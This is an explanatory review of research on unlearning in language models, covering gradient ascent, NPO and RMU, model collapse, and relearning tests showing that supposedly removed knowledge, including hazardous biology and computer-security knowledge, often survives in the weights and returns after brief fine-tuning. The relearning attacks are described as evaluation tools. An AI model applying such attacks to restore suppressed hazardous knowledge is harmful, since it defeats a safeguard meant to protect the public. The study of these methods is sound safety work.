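# Does destroying a model's general performance remove targeted knowledge from it?

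## Removing knowledge from a trained model, and the damage this can do

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking likely tokens one after another. In training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and score each prediction with a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the true next token a low probability. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates small changes to the weights that would lower the loss, makes them, and repeats the process. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, more specific set of texts after the main training (pretraining).

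A model picks up knowledge about the world as a by-product of training. It writes "1948" as the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) because a vast number of small adjustments to its weights have made that token the most likely one in that place. The year isn't stored as an entry in a table, so there is no obvious thing to delete. Unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

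Privacy law was an early motive for removing knowledge from models. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite the "right to be forgotten", under which people can require a company to delete their data, and the Korean chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Copyright holders have similar complaints; Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, cite the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. Another motive is preventing misuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They argue for unlearning because clever prompts can get around a model's refusals but can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

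Retraining a model from scratch without the texts that contain the targeted knowledge would remove that knowledge. But Jang and colleagues estimate that retraining takes about 3.5 million times as much computation as their unlearning method. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) add in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that developers cannot in practice check and filter a whole pretraining corpus precisely enough. Such a never-taught model therefore serves mostly as an ideal, and as a control in small experiments.

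Unlearning uses two datasets, a forget set containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. In a privacy case, the forget set is the person's data. For hazardous knowledge, it is a sample that has to represent a whole field. Li and colleagues used biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

### The main methods

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Jang and colleagues flipped the sign of the usual training loss, so that each step makes the text in the forget set less probable. On the sentence "The WHO was founded in 1948", this lowers the probability of each word at its position, including "1948".

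Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

Loss = −Loss_forget + α·Loss_retain

Ordinary gradient descent can then lower the total by raising the loss on the forget set or lowering the loss on the retain set. The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. At α = 0, only gradient ascent on the forget set remains. A smaller α strengthens the unlearning but gives everything else less protection.

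Both methods have a flaw that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, traced to the mathematics. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent never arrives anywhere. In a simple classifier they show that an example the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of roughly constant size: step one thousand pushes as hard as step one. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), multiplies the gradient for each example by a weight

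W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives to the text, p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning, and β a positive constant. At the start p equals p₀ and W is 1. With β = 1, once p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, W is about 0.02 and the pushing nearly stops. For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, they prove that under gradient ascent the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO only with its logarithm.

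Another approach is to train the model on falsehoods without reversing the sign of the loss. Deeb and Roger rewrite each wrong option of a multiple-choice question as a plain statement ("The WHO was founded in 1949") and fine-tune the model on these statements. Other researchers use random labels or the reply "I don't know" instead.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, acts inside the network. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which hands the next a long list of numbers, its activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the procedure: the experimenter draws a random direction u, multiplies it by a coefficient c, and fine-tunes until forget-set text produces activations close to c·u at a chosen layer. If h(x) stands for the activations that a text x produces at that layer, and h₀(x) for those of the original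 model, the loss is

Loss = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

The second term keeps retain-set activations where they were. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. According to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the experimenter also chooses which layers the fine-tuning may alter, and so how widely the change spreads. An earlier method related to RMU, which Li and colleagues called CUT, used a calculated direction instead of a random one. It subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" some subject from those for "You are a novice at" it.

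### How unlearning wrecks a model

General performance is how well the model does on tasks unrelated to the targeted knowledge. Collapse is a drop in general performance so large that the model does little better than guessing or produces incoherent text.

Setting α, the weight on RMU's retain term, too low can damage general performance. Deeb and Roger ran RMU with values of α from 1,000 down to 0. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell first, with little harm elsewhere, but at the lowest values accuracy on the retained questions dropped to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A retain term can also improve results on the forget set. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight in NPO from 0 to 2, the model's behavior on the forget set became more like that of a model never trained on that data, probably because it could still write a normal sentence with the wrong name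 in it. Above 2, the resemblance declined again.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, matters at least as much, and so does the number of removal requests. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied both on Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, using abstracts of scientific papers and computer code. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After unlearning the scores were as follows, with the forget set first in each pair:

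| Method | 100 requests, rate 3×10⁻⁶ | 100 requests, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 100 requests, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 6 requests, rate 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.8 / 14.4 | 9.1 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 36.3 / 36.1 |
| Gradient difference | 78.8 / 65.5 | 3.6 / 3.1 | 9.7 / 2.3 | 77.0 / 64.0 |
| NPO | 78.3 / 64.1 | 51.0 / 52.3 | 37.8 / 37.9 | 71.6 / 59.4 |
| Random labels | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 72.7 / 61.1 |

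A single request with gradient ascent at the lowest rate had left 65.4% and 54.0%, so most of the damage in the first column built up over the later requests. With gradient difference, unlike the other methods, a hundred requests at the lowest rate changed almost nothing, even on the forget set, but a rate less than twice as high made the model useless. Some rate in between may remove the targeted knowledge and spare the rest, but the range is narrow. In nearly every cell, the two numbers fall together.

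People request deletion at different times, so a deployed model normally has to handle successive requests. Each update changes weights that earlier updates have already altered, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) describes how the updates interfere with one another. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports a rapid, cumulative decline on both forget and retain data after only 25 requests. Earlier, Jang and colleagues had found that forgetting 128 passages at once damaged their models, but forgetting the same passages in four batches of 32 did almost no harm. However, four batches is a short sequence, and their method stopped unlearning each batch as soon as it met a threshold for forgetting.

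A collapsed model often produces recognisable nonsense, such as one word repeated. *ReLearn* explains this as a seesaw effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so when unlearning pushes the likeliest token down, the next likeliest rises, and it may also be sensitive. Further training pushes that one down too, until the probability is scattered over tokens unrelated to the question. One such model replied "at at" when asked how to contact a fictitious person. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), a small model continued passages from the Harry Potter books by repeating the word "Harry" after ascent-based unlearning on them.

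However, a model that writes incoherent text is not always reduced to guessing. In the *ReLearn* experiments, human raters gave the gradient-ascent model 1.02 out of 5 for fluency, yet it scored 44.2% on MMLU, a broad set of four-choice exam questions, against the original model's 45.2%. Li and colleagues saw a starker case with LLMU, the method from *Large Language Model Unlearning*. The model could no longer hold a conversation, and its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. But it kept most of the knowledge LLMU was supposed to remove, still answering 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, down from 65.5%.

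### Removal and suppression

None of the loss functions above contains a term for what the weights store. They measure outputs or activations, and a model can stop producing a fact without losing it. Deeb and Roger therefore define removal by the weights alone. Let θ be the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the correct answer to some question. Removal is complete if and only if

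I(U(θ);Y) = 0

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

Their example is whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose a coin toss had decided the year, and every text in the training data reported the result accurately. Developers train a model on those texts, make it unlearn the fact, and give the weights to an investigator with unlimited time and computing power, who must name the year. If the investigator can do no better than chance, the mutual information between the weights and the year is zero. If any method, however laborious, would give the right year 60% of the time, it is above zero. Zero mutual information allows the weights to vary between training runs for accidental reasons, but not because the year is different.

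The definition works only for facts that nobody could infer from general knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can tell that it wasn't founded in the Middle Ages, and unlearning the founding date won't change that. The definition also doesn't require the model to remain useful, so overwriting every weight with random numbers would count as perfect removal.

Knowledge is suppressed when the model does not show it but its weights still contain it. This may be true of a model that has learned to say "I don't know" whenever the WHO comes up, or of one that answers "at at at". Researchers can't toss the coin again and retrain a real model, so they have to estimate the mutual information from tests.

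### Why accuracy is not enough, and what relearning adds

The usual test for whether knowledge has been removed is a set of four-choice questions. One of Deeb and Roger's asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A model that guesses at random will get 25% right on average. On 157 questions, the size of their test sets, it would usually score between 18% and 32%, so small differences from 25% mean little. A large difference in either direction suggests that the model still has some of the knowledge. A model that scores 5% must still be able to tell the right answers from the others to avoid them so reliably, so it has not forgotten more than a model that scores 25%.

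A score of 25% is expected whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. The way to tell which has happened is relearning, which means briefly training the unlearned model further to test whether the knowledge returns. If a little fine-tuning restores the lost answers, and the fine-tuning data did not contain them, the weights must have held them all along.

Some probes are gentler than relearning, such as rephrasing the question, giving worked examples in the prompt, or rounding the weights to fewer digits. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that these fail on a collapsed model even where relearning succeeds, and they attribute this to the probes changing the weights little or not at all. Lee and colleagues also treat relearning as the main test. They run it at several learning rates and use the highest score, because a badly chosen rate could make a suppressed fact look absent.

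When a model recovers forgotten facts after further training, the training may have taught them afresh. To address this, Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that cannot be guessed from them. Lee and colleagues compare how quickly the model relearns the facts with how quickly a model that was never taught them learns them.

### The inference from collapse

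Suppose someone sets α to zero, raises the learning rate and keeps training until the model answers everything with "at at at". The model now fails the questions about the targeted knowledge along with all the others, so it would be natural to conclude that the targeted knowledge is gone.

Forgetting scores can make it seem that destroying a model's general performance removes the targeted knowledge. On one such measure in *ReLearn*, models ruined by gradient ascent scored a perfect 1.00, while the paper's own method, which kept the model fluent, scored 0.88. Someone who looked only at that measure would choose the ruined models. One could also argue that if mild unlearning leaves a fact in a model whose outputs look normal, harsher unlearning should reach the fact itself, and that a model that can no longer form a sentence seems unlikely to contain hidden knowledge. This also fits ordinary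 experience of physical damage, since a fire that burns down a library is expected to destroy every book in it.

A model with random weights fails at every task and contains no knowledge, but a model's general performance can also collapse while its weights are still far from random. Xu, Yue and colleagues point out that a small change to the weights, especially in the last layers, can shift the output probabilities enough to destroy accuracy while leaving the activations deeper in the network almost unchanged.

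## The view that knowledge survives the collapse of general performance

If a small change to the last layers can ruin a model's answers, a collapsed model may still contain facts it can no longer access. In that case, a little training, enough to get the model answering again, should also bring back facts that the training did not contain. Deeb and Roger designed their study to look for this kind of recovery, and they tested for it in increasingly damaged models.

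### Retraining on T

Earlier researchers who used relearning usually counted how many training steps or examples a model needed to recover its forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows what the count should be for a model that has actually lost the knowledge. Their test, retraining on T (RTT), avoids this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.

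The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from the others.
2. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Run the unlearning method on both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model the facts in V. Deeb and Roger checked this by running the same fine-tuning with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen them, and the model scored at most 31.2% on V. But fine-tuning on T can weaken whatever stops the model from answering, and because the unlearning method acted on both sets at once, the model may then be able to answer questions about V as well.

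They also state the goal of unlearning as a contest between a developer and an attacker:

U* = argmin_U max_A E[accuracy on V after A(U(θ), T)]

Here A is any procedure that takes the unlearned weights and the facts in T and tries to answer the questions in V, and E is the average over random splits. The best unlearning method, U*, is the one that minimizes the score of the most successful attack. RTT is one possible attack, so its score is a lower bound on that of the most successful one. A high score on V shows that knowledge has survived, but a low score doesn't rule out that another attack would have found it.

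The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining. Years consists of twentieth-century events and their dates. For MMLU, Deeb and Roger sorted the exam subjects into ten categories with little in common, used five for forgetting and kept the other five as the retain set. WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security. Deeb and Roger discarded questions that test a skill or closely resemble other questions.

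Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T and the fifth formed V. Deeb and Roger ran the test with two different choices of V and averaged the scores, which keeps the sampling error within about 5.5 percentage points. They applied unlearning to plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, because a method that only disrupts one format has not removed the fact.

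### How much came back

Deeb and Roger compared gradient difference, RMU and fine-tuning on random incorrect answers (RIA). They set the strength of each method so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value. Gradient difference and RMU cut accuracy on the forgotten facts sharply, and RIA cut it less. After RTT, accuracy on V was close to its original level on all three datasets.

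To put a number on this, they define

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

The original model also goes through RTT, because practice on T may make even an intact model slightly better at such questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on knowledge from pretraining, but far lower for two of the methods on birthdays the model had learned by fine-tuning.

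Suppose, for illustration, that the original model scores 80% on V after RTT, and that the unlearned model scores 30% before RTT and 72% after it. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. However, a model with no trace of the facts would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly, which gives a recovery rate of 25/80, or about 31%. If only accuracy above chance counts, the unlearned model has recovered (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 85%. This correction is small when recovery is high, and it would not make any of the methods in the study look successful.

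Two further checks make it less likely that Deeb and Roger had applied the methods badly. They ran RTT on a model that Li and colleagues, who devised RMU, had unlearned and released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also tested RepNoise, a technique that adds noise to a model's activations on harmful text to make later fine-tuning fail. They had to search a wider range of training settings than for the other methods, but the retrained RepNoise model then did as well on V as the original model did after the same retraining.

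### Taking away the protection for other abilities

The 88% figure comes from models that still worked, and the retain term that kept them working may explain why the unlearning methods failed. The targeted facts may share weights with the rest of a model's knowledge, in which case a term that protects the rest would protect those facts too. Without that term, the same methods might remove them.

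Deeb and Roger tested this on the Years data, using the RMU models for which they had lowered α step by step to zero. After RTT, which trained the models on other dates, accuracy on the dates they were supposed to have lost was still high, even for the models whose retain accuracy had fallen to 25%. Those models could no longer answer ordinary questions, but they still contained the targeted dates.

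They also repeated the comparison of all three methods with looser limits, allowing retain accuracy to fall by up to 10%, 30% and 100% (no limit). They report that RTT could recover pretraining knowledge even after large drops in retain accuracy. For runs without any retain loss, though, they write only that it "often" could, which implies that recovery was incomplete in some of them. They give no minimum recovery rate for those runs comparable to the 88%.

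Deeb and Roger conclude from these results that the need to preserve other abilities does not explain why the methods fail to remove knowledge. If it did, retraining should have failed to recover the knowledge once that need was gone. Roger's summary is that no technique came close to halving accuracy on V after retraining, even at unlearning strengths that start to destroy the model.

Greater strength may not have helped because of RMU's loss function. With α at zero, only the term ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² is left. It reaches its minimum once forget-set text produces the chosen noise at the chosen layer, and after that no gradient changes the weights, wherever the facts are stored. A lower α lets the noise spread to other subjects, which wrecks the model, but it does not direct the training towards the stored facts.

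The α sweep covered one method, one dataset and one model. A collapse caused by gradient ascent may leave less of the targeted knowledge behind, because gradient ascent's loss has no minimum and the weights keep changing for as long as it runs.

### Tests since 2024

Later work has confirmed the main finding for models that still function reasonably well. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, applied the same protocol to Zephyr-7B, using Years, MMLU and WMDP. With standard unlearning methods, retraining on any part of the forgotten material improved accuracy on the rest. With RMU, recovery was about 5% higher on average when they retrained on running text instead of questions, so RTT in its original form may understate how much knowledge survives.

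Qian and colleagues also reproduced the effect in models small enough to inspect. One was a simple classifier that separates clusters of points from a scattered background. After it unlearned two groups of clusters, A and B, its accuracy on A was 2%. Retraining on B alone raised this to 93%. In a one-layer language model with a three-token vocabulary, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 33% to 76%, compared with 91% before unlearning. The classifier is an imperfect analogy for facts because nearby clusters are not independent. When the researchers kept the groups apart, retraining on B restored much less accuracy on A, so part of the 93% probably reflects generalization from neighboring points.

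*Erase or Hide?* (2025) found a larger jump in language models that had been answering none of the forgotten questions correctly. After the models were retrained on a tenth of the forget set, their accuracy on the rest rose from 0% to more than 60% in the most extreme case. The two portions had no questions in common, although that is a weaker condition than the independence that RTT requires.

Knowledge can also return when the new training data is unrelated to it. In the same experiments, training on a thousand examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, restored some of the targeted knowledge in most of the models. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in image classifiers, where fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%.

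The closest evidence on collapse is an accidental finding in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), which reports an attempt to repair a model that had unlearned a set of news articles and become worse at answering questions in general. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the model's MMLU score from 33.2% to 40.8%, but also raised its score on facts from the forgotten articles from 40.2 to 58.1. The score on retained articles rose by only 2.2 points, so a general improvement in answering questions doesn't account for the change. The instructions are also unlikely to have covered the same news. However, the model's score for reproducing the forgotten articles word for word rose only slightly, from 12.3 to 14.3.

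Training on unrelated samples does not always restore unlearned knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) finds that in models unlearned with RMU-type methods, a small number of samples from the forget set, or related to it, restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated samples did not. This is probably because RMU changes how the model responds to the forbidden subject, and training on other subjects hardly affects that response. Attacks aimed at biology also restored knowledge of computer security. Biology texts don't teach computer security, so this is good evidence that the weights had kept that knowledge.

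### Why training on some facts frees others

Qian and colleagues suggest that unlearning installs a shared inhibitor, a single mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set. On their account, retraining on any part of the set disables this mechanism, so the rest of the knowledge returns too.

To test this, they tried to create several inhibitors instead of one. Their method, layered unlearning, first unlearns A while protecting B, then unlearns both. Retraining on B should then disable only the inhibitors that affect B and leave A suppressed by its own. After retraining on B, accuracy on A was 30% instead of 93% in the classifier, and 51% instead of 76% in the three-token language model. This supports the idea of a shared inhibitor. It also means a method can resist RTT by suppressing knowledge in a more complicated way, without removing any of it.

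A mathematical account comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They treat a model's activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many different texts share them. Unlearning mostly shifts activations along these dominant directions. With some simplifying assumptions, the share of a shift that relearning reverses is

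Share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·n)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, n the number of relearning steps and c a positive constant. As an illustration, take a dominant direction for which c·σ²·n is 3. Relearning reverses 95% of the shift. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%. In their measurements, relearning often undid more than 90% of the change in the dominant directions.

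This would also explain how a model's general performance can be severely damaged yet easily recovered. Pushing activations along directions that many texts share disrupts performance on unrelated subjects, but further training restores those directions fastest.

Xiao and colleagues ran RTT on Llama 3.1 8B, a successor to the model in the 2024 study. Each entry below gives accuracy on the forgotten facts before and after RTT, with the unlearned model's MMLU score in brackets. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.1 on MMLU before unlearning.

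| Method | Years | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 46.1 → 64.0 (63.9) | 25.1 → 57.0 (61.3) | 29.0 → 69.0 (56.1) |
| NPO | 27.9 → 63.4 (58.5) | 23.9 → 57.1 (60.6) | 25.9 → 66.7 (51.9) |
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 (56.8) | 28.7 → 54.6 (52.8) | 26.7 → 49.8 (45.5) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 (63.8) | 25.9 → 31.6 (64.7) | 22.8 → 26.4 (64.5) |

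RTT restored nearly all the knowledge after gradient ascent and NPO, even where the MMLU score had dropped by 13 points. The exception was RMU on biology, where RTT restored only about 60% of the lost accuracy. RMU on biology also did the most general damage of anything in the table, removing about half of the model's above-chance MMLU score. The heavier damage may have begun to remove some of the knowledge, but the evidence is weak because V contained only about 29 biology questions.

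The method in the last row builds on MLP Breaking, which trains parts of the network to give outputs unlike their original ones on forget-set text. On its own, MLP Breaking also changes mostly the dominant directions, so the method adds CIR and MCU to steer the changes away from them. The combination did the least general damage on computer security and biology, and it allowed the least recovery on all three datasets. If removing knowledge required destroying general performance, one would expect the opposite. However, the combination may not have removed the knowledge either, since the formula predicts low recovery whenever changes lie in directions that training reverses slowly. The combination also performed well on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but Xiao and colleagues did not run the older methods on those two models, so they did not test whether knowledge survives gradient ascent or RMU there.

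### Models that stay collapsed

None of the models in that table had collapsed, but Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, include several that had. They applied twelve unlearning methods to four models, then retrained nearly all the resulting models on fifty documents from the forget corpus. This test is weaker than RTT because it has no split into independent facts and uses a single, deliberately modest amount of training.

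On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU left general accuracy almost intact, and retraining restored almost all of the targeted knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, compared with 69.8% before unlearning. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA reduced the same model to guessing on every subject. Retraining those three versions raised their accuracy on the targeted questions by at most 1.2 percentage points, and their general accuracy was still between 25% and 29%.

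Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the low recovery in these three models to the collapse itself. The low recovery therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because we can't tell what a model's weights contain while it still can't answer questions on any subject. They also point out that stronger retraining would recover more from every model. Xu, Yue and colleagues, for example, brought a Yi-6B model from 0% back to 78.2% on its forget set. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the TRIAGE experiments, adds little evidence because most of the methods hardly changed it, so there was almost no forgetting to reverse.

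General accuracy did not predict which collapsed models would recover accuracy on the targeted questions. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both left Zephyr-7B at about 26% on general questions. After the same retraining, the gradient-ascent model's average accuracy on the targeted questions rose from 24.5% to 41.0%, regaining a little over half of what it had lost, while the gradient-difference model gained 0.3 points.

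## The view that enough damage does remove knowledge

Damage can remove knowledge. Resetting every weight to a random value removes everything a model knew, because the new weights don't depend on the old ones. People disagree about how much damage is needed, what kind, and whether unlearning ever causes that much. Some collapsed models in the TRIAGE experiments barely improved with further training, and may have been closer to a full reset than the models whose facts came back.

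### Two collapses that look alike

Xu, Yue and colleagues classify the results of unlearning by measuring accuracy three times: on the original model (weights θ₀), after unlearning (θ_u) and after relearning (θ_r). If E(θ) is the accuracy of a model with weights θ, the two quantities of interest are

Drop after unlearning = E(θ₀) − E(θ_u)

Drop after relearning = E(θ₀) − E(θ_r)

Forgetting is catastrophic if unlearning causes a large drop in performance on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if relearning brings performance on the forget set back close to its original level. This gives four regimes, and unlearning aims for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and concede that these would be hard to set. They relearn with no more data than the forget set contained, and in their main experiments they use the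 forget set itself.

The clearest comparison comes from unlearning with random labels, where the model trains on forget-set texts in which random tokens replace the true ones. After a hundred successive unlearning requests at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 0.4% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 0.7% on the retain set. (An appendix to the paper gives 3.8% and 3.2% for this run, which is still a collapse.) Relearning raised the scores to 80.5% and 65.3%. At ten times the learning rate, both scores fell to 0.0%, and relearning raised them only to 4.3% and 2.8%. Accuracy before relearning could not have predicted which of the two models would recover.

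Relearning gave the following scores for the methods and settings in the earlier table of unlearning results, again with the forget set first:

| Method | 100 requests, rate 3×10⁻⁶ | 100 requests, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 100 requests, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 6 requests, rate 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 80.8 / 65.2 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 2.1 / 1.8 | 70.5 / 58.7 |
| Gradient difference | 81.8 / 65.5 | 81.2 / 65.1 | 2.2 / 2.6 | 61.6 / 54.4 |
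| NPO | 81.2 / 65.5 | 82.7 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 45.6 | 71.2 / 59.4 |
| Random labels | 80.5 / 65.3 | 80.8 / 65.3 | 4.3 / 2.8 | 72.7 / 61.1 |

On Yi-6B, only a high learning rate combined with many requests produced a collapse that relearning couldn't reverse. Even then, NPO, which stops lowering a text's probability once it is low, avoided a complete collapse. Five other models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, behaved similarly under gradient ascent. After relearning, none scored above 4.5% on the forget set at learning rates of 5×10⁻⁵ or 6×10⁻⁵, but all recovered almost completely at rates about a tenth as high.

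The amount of damage needed also depends on the subject. When the forget set consisted of mathematics problems, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 80.1% to zero. Relearning restored the score to 77.8% after six unlearning requests but did not raise it at all after a hundred, although Yi-6B had recovered fully from a hundred requests at the same learning rate.

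### Looking inside the collapsed models

Xu and colleagues looked for a measurement that would distinguish these cases without any relearning. Their main one, the mean PCA distance, compares the activations of the original and the unlearned model on the same texts. At each layer, principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most. The experimenters then work out the average position of the texts along these two directions in each model and measure how far it has moved. Averaged over all L layers, the distance is

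D = (1/L) · Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts along the two directions at one layer. They published detailed figures for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, averaged over four runs of a hundred requests each:

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
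| 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.05 → 2.1 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

Accuracy was below 10% at both higher rates, but the distance was more than ten times as large in the model that did not recover. The distance varied a good deal between runs (the 95% confidence interval for the 133.2 is 60 to 206), but the difference between the models was still clear.

However, a given distance does not mean the same thing in every model. Another collapsed version of Yi-6B recovered from a distance of 31.7, and Qwen3-14B recovered from 40.4, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from 33.9. To interpret a distance, one would first have to unlearn and relearn the same model at several strengths.

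A large distance also doesn't show that knowledge is gone. If unlearning added the same large vector to the activations for every text, the average position would move a long way, but the differences between texts would not change. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another of their measurements, avoids this problem. It compares how similar the model's activations are for each pair of texts before and after unlearning, so a uniform shift has no effect on it. A value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged, and a value near 0 means it has nothing in common with the original. In the gradient-ascent runs that did not recover, CKA fell almost to zero in most layers and stayed low after relearning, so these models no longer represented texts in anything like the old way.

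This is reasonable evidence of deep damage, but it concerns activations, and knowledge is stored in weights. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so if the first few layers produce meaningless output, the activations in every later layer will look nothing like the originals, even if the weights there are intact.

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of collapse by the way changes in different layers combine. For a network with two layers, W₁ and W₂, and changes E₁ and E₂ (and leaving out the nonlinear functions between layers), the result is

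(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁

If the changes are small, the last term is negligible, and the network calculates what it did before with modest errors added. Making each change ten times larger multiplies E₂W₁ and W₂E₁ by ten but E₂E₁ by a hundred. In a network with dozens of layers, some terms combine three or more changes and grow faster still. This would explain why a tenfold higher learning rate can turn a temporary collapse into a lasting one. Like CKA, though, this explanation describes what the network calculates, not whether an investigator could still recover W from W + E.

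### Whether the lasting collapse removed the targeted knowledge

The models that did not recover failed even though they had trained on the forgotten texts themselves. A healthy model that had never seen those texts would presumably have done far better, since much of any text is predictable from a general command of English or code. So the models failed because they had lost the use of nearly everything they had learned, not just the targeted knowledge.

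Results on other tasks confirm this. After relearning, Yi-6B from the random-label run at the high rate scored 19.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, about the 20% expected from guessing. It scored zero on GSM8K. The knowledge it was meant to keep was as absent as the targeted knowledge, so the experiment gives no evidence that unlearning removed one without the other.

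In the run at the low rate, by contrast, relearning raised CommonsenseQA from 19.3% to 72.2% and GSM8K from 2.2% to 39.2%, both within a point of the original scores. The relearning data was code and abstracts of scientific papers, which would hardly teach a model common sense in such a short time, so that knowledge must have survived the collapse.

The lasting collapse may mean only that relearning stopped too soon. One sign of this is perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. After random-label unlearning at the high rate, Yi-6B had a perplexity of about 64,000 on the forget set. Its vocabulary contains 64,000 tokens, so it did no better than a model that gives every token the same probability. Relearning lowered the perplexity to about 4,100, still far above the original model's 3.8. Models pass through similar values early in ordinary training,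 while they learn which tokens are common.

Xu and colleagues also measured how the amount and type of relearning data affect recovery, using a version of Yi-6B that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% on the forget set. The table gives its accuracy on the forget set after relearning on three kinds of data, with the amount as a share of the size of the forget set:

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
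|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Relearning this model on a small amount of retain data produced no recovery, so an experimenter who stopped there might have called the collapse irreversible. Ten times as much of the same data restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Because the retain set did not contain the forgotten texts, this recovery is better evidence that something survived than relearning on the forget set could give. It is less clean evidence than RTT provides, since part of the accuracy on any text reflects general ability.

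Gentler tests would have missed the surviving knowledge. On the same collapsed model, neither prompting nor quantization (rounding the weights to four bits) gave an accuracy above 0.03%.

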